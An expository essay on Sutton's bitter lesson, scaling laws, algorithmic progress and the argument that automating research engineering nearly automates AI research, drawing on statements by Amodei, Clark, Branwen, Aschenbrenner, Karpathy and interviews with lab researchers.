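# The bitter lesson and the belief that automating engineering automates AI research

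## What the bitter lesson says and what it leaves open

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use ever more computation have repeatedly ended up beating methods built on what people know about a problem. The name comes from a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards).

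Many people at leading AI companies hold a similar but broader belief that AI advances mainly through more computing power ("compute"), more data and a great deal of engineering, and only rarely through clever new ideas. This scaling-centred view matters for automation because, if engineering is most of AI research, an AI system that can do the engineering can do most of the research. Companies could then hand much of the work of building the next generation of systems to the current one. Sutton did not make this argument, and a reader can reject it while accepting everything in his essay.

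### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this as a generalisation of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He says most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant. The obvious way to improve a system is then to put human knowledge into it, and this works within the life of a typical project. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but Sutton thinks few do, because time is limited and people grow attached to the approach they have worked on.

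He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit the game's special structure. The same happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, but the programs that finally succeeded combined search at scale with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did far more computation, and deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, early researchers looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks do much better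 with only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image.

The lesson is bitter because researchers find it satisfying to build their own understanding of a problem into a system, and doing so helps at first, but this knowledge-based approach is eventually defeated. Sutton writes that the chess specialists "were not good losers" and complained that brute-force search was not how people played chess. He advises researchers to stop building in the contents of minds, which he considers endlessly complex, and to build in only the methods by which a system can discover them itself.

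Sutton contrasts human knowledge about one particular domain with general methods that improve with more computation. Both are kinds of idea, so he is not setting compute against ideas. Search and learning are algorithms that somebody had to invent, and hidden Markov models and convolution are mathematics. His account of speech recognition includes both compute and ideas, since computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He does not discuss how hard such means are to find, or how many attempts fail before each one is found.

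Sutton's examples also relied more on human knowledge than his essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and computing, pointed out in notes on the essay that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, examined roughly 200 million positions a second but also scored them with about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One of these features, a rule about rooks standing behind certain pawns, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Later programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero needed no chess knowledge beyond the rules of the game, which fits the essay well. But Nielsen guesses, and admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

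Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, but Nielsen objects that the word could mean five years or a hundred. The thesis therefore gives little guidance to a company planning for the next decade, and a hybrid of general methods and human insight may well be the best choice in the meantime. On some problems, human insight has also contributed more than hardware over the long run. Nielsen's example is integer factorisation, where better algorithms have contributed far more than Moore's law.

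### Three claims that share a name

People who invoke the bitter lesson in arguments about the future of AI may mean any of three things. One is Sutton's historical claim that, over several decades, general methods using more computation have beaten methods that rely on built-in knowledge. This claim looks sound to supporters and sceptics alike in games and speech. It looks weaker in fields such as physics, where researchers quoted by Nielsen report that building known symmetries into a network lets them solve problems that would otherwise be hopeless.

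The scaling forecast is a different claim. It holds that present methods, meaning large neural networks trained first to predict text, will keep improving as companies add compute and data. History does not guarantee this. Some other general method could displace today's networks, as they displaced hidden Markov models, and Sutton himself has since voiced doubts about language models. The main cause of growth in compute also differs from the one in his essay. Moore's law amounts to growth of about 1.4 times a year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. Falling prices cannot explain growth that fast, so much of it must come from companies spending more, and spending can stop when a long fall in prices may not. In a passage Nielsen quotes, the essayist Gwern Branwen described OpenAI's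 early strategy as a bet that "the scaling hypothesis is true", which led the company to change its corporate form to raise the money.

The labour claim is that most of the work of AI research is engineering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar but weaker claim in *Automating AI Research*, published in his newsletter Import AI in May 2026. He described AI systems that write code, and increasingly test and check it, as good enough to "automate a major component of AI R&D", rather than most of it.

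Only the labour claim bears directly on automation. If the historical claim is true but each new general method took a rare insight to find, an AI system that could only do engineering would still leave people to supply those insights. If the historical claim is false and hand-built knowledge works better, engineering might make up even more of AI research, because somebody has to write and debug thousands of features like Deep Blue's. A very strong reading of the bitter lesson even counts against fast automated research, because if compute explains nearly all progress, extra researchers add little, whether they are people or machines.

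### Scaling laws

The main quantitative support for the scaling forecast comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out the first influential ones for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that the loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, fell smoothly as model size, data and compute increased. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% when data and compute were not the bottleneck.

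They also found that changing a network's shape, measured as the ratio of width to depth, by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss when the number of parameters was fixed. This result understandably encourages the scaling-centred view, but it concerns variations on the transformer and provides little evidence of what inventing the transformer was worth.

Two years later, a team at DeepMind corrected part of this account. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to a network shrink during training. The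 earlier team had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter training look worse than it was. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on more than four times the data and did better on a wide range of tests.

Their formula is still the most common starting point:

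L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know for certain which word comes next in a text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of data. Researchers fit the five constants E, A, B, a and b to the results of many training runs.

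The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made matters worse. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected ones agree with Chinchilla:

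L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main conclusions also hold despite a dispute over how to count Chinchilla's parameters. The figures below are calculated for three model sizes, each with 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each row uses a hundred times the compute of the row above.

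| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the next by only 0.18. Each hundredfold increase shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor of 1.8172 to about 44% of its previous size. This means the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 8% to 12% and then to 14%, with a ceiling of about 16%.

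The loss also depends on how compute is divided between model size and training data. Suppose a developer uses the first hundredfold increase in compute entirely to enlarge the model, training 100 billion parameters on the original 20 billion tokens. The loss would be 2.245, compared with 2.131 for the balanced model with the same compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens would have a loss of at least 2.173.

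This regularity makes scaling laws useful to companies, because developers can estimate what a larger dataset or model would gain them before they commit to an expensive run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The estimates become less reliable the further they go beyond the runs used to fit them. The largest models behind the constants above had about 16 billion parameters, so the bottom row is already an extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. So a scaling law supports the forecast fairly well for the next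 step up and much less well for several steps. Developers also can't tell from the predicted loss which particular skills a model will have.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

The constants in a scaling law describe one way of training models, and researchers keep finding better ways. This algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) call one algorithm twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. They calculate, for example, that Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

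Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. For example, a training run of 10^24 operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 if its methods need a quarter of the compute that the reference year's methods needed. If better methods halve the compute required each year, effective compute doubles every year on unchanged hardware.

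Ho and colleagues build this into the formula above by replacing N and D with an "effective" model size and an "effective" dataset size, which both grow exponentially with the calendar year even when the real quantities stay fixed. This simplification treats the gain as equal for small and large models, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reasons to doubt. Ho and colleagues' estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step.

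The labour claim faces a further difficulty, because a reduction in compute looks the same whether it came from a brilliant idea or from months of careful tuning. Chinchilla took both ideas and engineering. Training over 400 models was a large engineering job, but it took judgement to suspect that an accepted result rested on a badly chosen schedule. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't show whether ideas or engineers drive the field.

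### Which parts of research are engineering

Assessing the labour claim requires a description of the work itself. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is a first attempt. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy by their tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's version has over sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI staff rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. They acknowledge that the ratings are quite subjective.

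"Build" and "run" are research engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure, debugging experiments and making training runs work at scale. Epoch AI's "run" category includes watching training runs for problems, maintaining large clusters of chips and keeping the service reliable for customers.

Deciding which problems and experiments to pursue, and when to give up on them, is research judgement, also called research taste. Designing experiments and analysing results involve both engineering and judgement. Judgement is needed to pick the comparison that would settle the question and to decide whether to trust a surprising result. Producing the plots is engineering, and working out the details of an experiment that someone has already chosen mostly is too. Communicating results fits neither category well and may matter least for automation, since, as Epoch AI notes, AI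 systems might not need to write each other summary memos.

A single job can involve both engineering and judgement. Restarting a training run after a chip fails is engineering, but abandoning an expensive run because the early results look wrong is a judgement. Epoch AI divided tasks that involve taste more finely, because people disagree about how to count them. One example is choosing whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training.

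Some evidence suggests that the distinction marks a real difference in what AI systems can do. Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they considered engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but they illustrate why counting tasks cannot settle the labour claim. Most of the sixty-odd tasks could be engineering while a few decisions about what to try determine how much that engineering achieves. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* applies the point to compute, arguing that a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware.

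## The case that automating engineering nearly automates AI research

People who hold the scaling-centred view agree that somebody has to decide what to try, but they think most of those decisions are easy, because the next step is usually to make the best existing system bigger and fix whatever breaks. If so, an AI system that is good at research engineering could advance the field without being good at coming up with new ideas. Several people who helped build today's leading models have argued something like this, though they differ on how far the argument holds.

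### From a memo about compute to an argument about labour

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote an early version at OpenAI in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017, although he also remembers that GPT-1, which came out in 2018, was new at the time. He summarised the memo for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His hypothesis was that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. He thinks he listed seven:

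- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting the next token or earning rewards
- two items to do with numerical stability, which keeps a large training run from breaking down.

Amodei regards Sutton's later essay as basically the same hypothesis, and he still holds it. He told Patel that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady gains from longer training that developers first saw in text prediction. Patel was less sure, and asked why companies build special practice environments to teach models to use a spreadsheet or a web browser if the models are such good general learners. Amodei answered that the aim is to give models a variety of tasks rather than to cover every task they might need. GPT-2 began to generalise once OpenAI trained it on a broad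 sample of the web, and he expects the same from a broad sample of tasks.

Only one of the seven items on Amodei's list is compute. Researchers and engineers still have to gather the data, choose the objective and keep training numerically stable. Amodei plays down the need to invent a new method for each new ability.

Gwern Branwen made the case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but it used a design from early 2018 that Branwen considered obsolete. Even so, it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen took this as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge.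 He thought DeepMind believed instead that researchers must find the right algorithm for each component of intelligence, using compute as a tool to find them.

Branwen once doubted the hypothesis because no general algorithms existed for the compute to run. By 2020 he had changed his mind: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". He also quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said the ideas had all been there but the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction to put them together.

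The importance of conviction is a problem for anyone who wants to play down research judgement. In Branwen's account, Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3, but didn't because they did not believe in scaling. OpenAI's advantage was a very clear example of research judgement, because it chose the right direction when most of the field disagreed.

Amodei and Branwen wrote about what makes models better, but neither argued that AI could take over the work of improving them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that connection in June 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He called the job of an AI researcher "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things": read the literature, come up with questions or ideas, run experiments to test them, interpret the results and repeat. He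 also argued that some of the biggest breakthroughs of the previous decade were simple, such as rescaling the numbers passing through a network (normalisation) and adding a layer's input to its output (residual connections). He described the change from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to Hoffmann and colleagues' as a bug fix.

An idea that is simple to state may still be hard to find, and that bug went uncorrected for two years. Aschenbrenner also doesn't base his case on engineering. He asks readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind GPT-1, rather than 100 million junior software engineers.

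Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, gave the best example of progress delayed by engineering in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and o3 about six months later. McGrew thought the most interesting difference was that o3 could use tools while it reasoned. OpenAI already wanted this feature when it was training o1, but found it difficult to build. McGrew predicted that people looking back from 2035 would see no new fundamental concepts since the transformer, large-scale pre-training (the initial training on text) and reasoning.

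McGrew called the refinement of those concepts "extremely hard", and he expected the next step in reasoning to be much less obvious than adding tools. He said OpenAI gave engineers and researchers the same title, "member of the technical staff", because researchers with doctorates at older laboratories such as Google Brain had left the data and the code to software engineers, and so didn't understand the systems side of their own research. Radford, by contrast, wrote his own code to collect data and looked closely at the results. If McGrew is right, engineering takes up much of even a celebrated researcher's day, but researchers also get some of their ideas from doing it. That makes it harder for them to hand the engineering to AI and keep the judgement for themselves.

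Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was working independently in March 2026, states the case most boldly. He let an AI agent run 700 experiments over two days on the training of a small language model. The agent found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%, according to Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*. Karpathy predicted that every leading lab would do the same. Their code is far more complicated than the 630 lines his agent worked with, but he wrote that handling it was "just engineering". He expected swarms of agents to tune small models and try the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales, while humans would "(optionally) contribute on the edges". He limited the claim to goals that can be measured efficiently, either directly or through a stand-in such as the performance of a smaller network.

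### General relativity or Lego

Clark's May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* contains the fullest version of the argument. He asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. If it is like discovering relativity, progress depends on radical new ideas, which Clark doesn't think AI systems can produce yet. But he suspects they may not need to, because most of the work is closer to building with Lego.

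Clark bases this on how the field advances. Occasionally someone has an idea that makes everything far more efficient. His examples are the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The rest of the time, researchers take a system that performs well and scale up some aspect of it, such as the data or the compute. They see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. Clark says very little of this requires insights from far outside the field. Many other projects repeat existing experiments with different settings. He grants that intuition helps researchers pick the settings, but says an AI system can pick them too.

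Clark then compares this work with what AI systems could do in early 2026. Many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours. By then the best models could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours, but they succeeded half the time at that length, so a person or another system still had to catch the failures. The models could also supervise other AI agents, which let them combine many small jobs into a large one. Clark adds a series of benchmark results and concludes that AI can already automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering".

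He therefore thinks it "feels safe to bet" that even uncreative AI systems can push themselves forward, though more slowly than if they had novel insights. But he writes, "It is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate", because some parts of research may require different skills from engineering.

Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He expects a demonstration with smaller models within a year or two. He repeated the forecast to Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and added that the trend would, if anything, speed up.

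For 2027 Clark gives only 30%, because he thinks research needs some creativity and unorthodox ideas, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. If engineering were nearly all of research, and AI could already do nearly all the engineering, 2027 should look quite likely. His 60% is therefore partly a bet that models will become more creative. If the forecast hasn't come true by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent the way past it.

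In May, Clark thought the signs of creativity were faint. Ten years after the program AlphaGo played its famous move 37, he saw no more impressive example of machine insight, and he counted this as weak evidence against his view. He has since become more confident. In a later issue of his newsletter, he quotes a startup whose AI system had proved a conjecture by the third day of a run, with every step checked by the proof assistant Lean. He writes there that the world is in the early stages of a "singularity", meaning a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Still, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in October 2026, he described one human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, according to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of him.

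### Tools, resources and rare "eureka" moments

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark. It repeats much of Clark's essay, including the loop, the two examples of rare breakthroughs and Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, so the two are not independent sources. *When AI builds itself* adds the company's backing, evidence from inside Anthropic and a more direct answer to the obvious objection.

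Favaro and Clark, too, separate engineering from deciding what to try. They report that Claude, Anthropic's model, can find its own method for solving a loosely described engineering problem. For example, when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two or three days. Claude can also match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remains much worse at choosing goals.

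The objection is that choosing goals matters most, so Claude is only a capable assistant. Favaro and Clark reply that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale up existing systems and fix them, which is the kind of work Claude does well. They also claim that large-scale progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how fast a lab can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how soon it gets the results.

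This claim goes further than anything in Clark's essay, where a lack of new ideas would at least slow progress. It also concedes a limit, because AI systems can write better tools but can't make more chips.

Anthropic also offers what it calls a conservative reading of its evidence, in which Claude never acquires good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic puts at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Claude would do everything else. Each researcher would steer far more work, and progress would still accelerate. Anthropic thinks this is roughly where the field is heading, with AI development largely automated while people choose directions and judge results. In September 2026 the company said that Claude led about 26% of its research and development, up from zero in February, but always with human oversight (Waldvogel, 2026, *Anthropic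 says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building*).

### The argument step by step

None of these authors sets out every step. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most progress in AI comes from scaling up methods that already work and repairing what breaks. Original ideas are rare.
2. Scaling up and repairing are research engineering.
3. AI systems can do almost all research engineering, or soon will.
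4. Companies will keep supplying the compute that this work uses.
5. Therefore AI systems can keep AI progress going without original ideas, though perhaps more slowly. (This is the weak conclusion.)
6. The research judgement that remains is either too small a part of the work to hold back the rest, or a skill that AI systems will soon acquire.
7. Therefore automating engineering is nearly the same as automating AI research. (This is the strong conclusion.)

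The first premise is about how often rare ideas come, and it doesn't establish how much each one is worth. If one idea every five years produced most of a field's gains and routine scaling produced the rest, the field would still look from day to day just as Clark describes. The loop also needs something that scales, and Branwen's version of the hypothesis applies only after researchers have found it.

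The premise that repair is engineering fits o3 well, because OpenAI knew what it wanted and spent months building it. It fits Chinchilla less well, because the loop has no step where a team decides to distrust a published result that everyone is using.

Most of the published evidence concerns the premise that AI can do the engineering, and its strength depends on what people count. Amodei told Patel that a model writing 90% of the lines of code is a very weak criterion. Doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up clusters and testing features, is a much higher bar. In February 2026 he expected models to handle coding from end to end within one or two years. Hardly anyone defends the premise about compute at length, though Anthropic lists a shortage of chips or electricity among the things that could stall the trend.

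If these premises hold, the weak conclusion follows, but "perhaps more slowly" covers a wide range of outcomes. McGrew points out that a model's intelligence rises only with the logarithm of its training compute, so each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last. A lab that only scaled and repaired its models might keep making progress for years, but the compute required would soon become absurd. New ideas are one way the field has limited the compute it needs.

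The strong conclusion depends on the sixth step, and few of these authors reach that conclusion by arguing from engineering alone. Amodei's memo and Branwen's essay support only the premise that scaling matters more than new methods. McGrew also supports that premise but denies that the remaining work is easy. Karpathy comes closest to the strong conclusion, but only for problems where measuring success takes few resources. Aschenbrenner expects fully automated research because he expects AI systems to match the best researchers at everything, including coming up with ideas. Clark's evidence supports the weak conclusion, which he calls a safe bet, but his 60% forecast requires something close to the strong one. Anthropic asserts the weak conclusion and considers it plausible that AI systems will build their own successors unaided.

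### Judgement as one more capability

Some people think judgement matters in AI research but still expect full automation, because models could acquire judgement too. Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability" that systems fail at for a while and then get good at. Models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny, solve riddles about language or keep track of what different people believe, and now they can. Anthropic also cites an internal test in which newer versions of Claude were better at proposing the next step in research sessions that had gone off course.

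Aschenbrenner suggests how this could happen. An intern at a leading lab told him that a senior researcher kept dismissing the intern's proposed experiments as unnecessary because the results were already predictable. The senior researcher had learned to predict them through years of trying things out on models. An AI system could read the entire literature, learn from every experiment the lab had run and train directly on predicting the outcomes of millions more. On this account, taste is largely the ability to predict results, and AI systems could get far more practice at it than any person.

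This is a serious argument, but predicting results is only part of choosing what to work on. A researcher must also decide which results would be worth having, and that is harder to turn into training data because the answer may take years to arrive and people may still disagree about it. Amodei is very confident about tasks whose results someone can check and slightly less confident about others, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel, though he says models already apply skills from the first group to the second. Karpathy doesn't expect the gains to transfer smoothly to work that is hard to measure, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse". Favaro and Clark themselves call it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce good judgement about what to work on.

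The fallback also changes the argument. If AI systems will also acquire judgement, they can do all of the research, and it no longer matters whether engineering makes up 95% of the work or 50%. The argument then depends on a stronger scaling forecast, that more compute and data will produce judgement. Scaling laws can't settle that, since they predict only a model's loss.

The two arguments are strongest together. Automated engineering speeds up experiments and training runs, so if judgement improves as models improve, good judgement arrives sooner. The weak conclusion then has to hold for only a few years, until models can choose research directions themselves. This is probably the best way to understand Clark's forecast, in which progress is uncreative now and the rest is dated to 2028.

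### How much judgement is too much

How small does the remaining judgement have to be before it stops mattering? Amdahl's law gives a rough answer. Computer engineers use it to work out how much faster a whole program runs when they speed up only part of it, and both Amodei and Anthropic apply it to AI research. Suppose that judgement takes a share j of the total working time and stays at human speed, while everything else runs s times faster. Then:

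overall speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j)/s)

If 5 of every 100 hours of research are judgement and the rest of the work runs 10 times faster, the other 95 hours shrink to 9.5. The total falls to 14.5 hours, which makes the research about 6.9 times faster overall. Even if the other work took no time, the 5 hours of judgement would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 20 times. With 20 hours of judgement, the other 80 shrink to 8 and the total is 28 hours. The overall speed-up is then about 3.6 times, and it could not exceed 5.

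| Share of judgement | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the top row, which uses Edison's literal 1%, automating engineering is almost the same as automating research. The 30% row matches an example from Aschenbrenner, who concedes that automating 70% of the job would leave the remaining 30% as the bottleneck. He expects research to run ten times faster overall, which is impossible if people still do more than 10% of the work at their old speed, so his forecast depends on AI systems that can do the whole job.

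Anthropic's conservative reading uses the same calculation from the researcher's side. Someone who used to spend 2 hours of a 40-hour week on direction, and now spends all 40, can direct 20 times as much work. This assumes that the person chooses as well for the twentieth project as for the first. It also assumes that direction took about 5% of the person's time, and Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at a single-digit figure. A survey of how researchers spend their time would struggle to distinguish 5% from 20%, but a 20% share would lower the ceiling from 20 times as much work to 5 times.

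In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up the whole process by perhaps 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. If AI made part of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, that part would be only about 14 to 19% of the total to produce an overall gain of this size. Yet by his account, models were already writing about 90% of the code at Anthropic. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the share of research it has taken over. Amodei expected the gain to keep growing as the company removed the remaining obstacles.

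The formula assumes a fixed share of judgement, but automating engineering could raise or lower that share. More experiments produce more results for people to interpret, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck and that its staff have more ideas than they can pursue. On the other hand, a lab that can try all twenty options doesn't need someone who can guess the best one. Karpathy's agent found its improvements partly by trying many options.

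The formula also assumes that AI doesn't help people make decisions. If AI let them make equally good decisions in half the time, the speed-up in the 20% case would rise from 3.6 to 5.6, above the old ceiling. The formula measures how fast people and machines complete a given amount of work. This matches the pace of progress only if each advance takes no more work than the last.

Finally, the calculation assumes that compute is not scarce. "Everything else" includes the experiments themselves, and a training run that occupies a set of chips for a week still takes a week even if an AI system wrote the code in a minute. Suppose 30 of the 100 hours go to waiting for experiments, 5 to judgement and 65 to engineering. Making the engineering ten times faster then makes the work as a whole about 2.4 times faster, compared with 6.9 times in the simple calculation.

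## Whether lab researchers hold this view and whether it explains their forecasts

The people quoted so far are mostly founders, executives and prominent former employees. There is much less evidence about what ordinary lab researchers believe, and it comes mainly from three sets of interviews with 38 people, about half of whom had worked at a leading AI company. The interviewees are anonymous, so a few may have taken part more than once.

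### What researchers told interviewers

Owen spoke to eight people for his 2024 study. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a startup. All of them described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six also stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, although these seem to take little time. One pointed out that a project on an unimportant topic will itself be unimportant. So these researchers accepted half of the labour claim, that engineering takes most of the hours, but engineering doesn't determine whether a project is worth doing.

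All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. Two thought AI agents would be able to carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, which might cover half or more of their own current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect. One interviewee called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. By May 2026, Clark was describing systems close to what the two most optimistic interviewees had expected for 2029, so the most optimistic forecasts about engineering were the most accurate.

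Owen also showed the interviewees two test tasks. One was to replace part of a language model with one that needs less computation and measure the effect, and the other was to fix a timing bug in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight thought AI systems that could do such tasks would significantly automate AI research. The most sceptical replied that in really new work, writing the code yourself is how you keep track of the decisions you will later have to question.

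Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times the labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. This scenario assumed that AI can do the research, and the interviewees estimated how quickly the company would make a given amount of progress. The last column below gives their guesses at how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if the experiments were better designed.

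| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up | Better-designed experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years, 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% faster |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times | a smaller gain than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months, 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times at first, then about 3 | 2 to 5 times |
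| 5 | 3 years in 1, 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times at first, then 5 to 10 | 10 to 15% faster |

Even the most optimistic of the five estimated only 20 times the progress from 900 times the labour. Most of them attributed this to the time experiments take to run, which depends on compute. So believing that progress depends on compute can also make a forecast more cautious.

The interviewees also disagreed about judgement. One called choosing the best experiments a crucial skill, but thought many people already do it well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get at it. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the imagined workforce would run more of those. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

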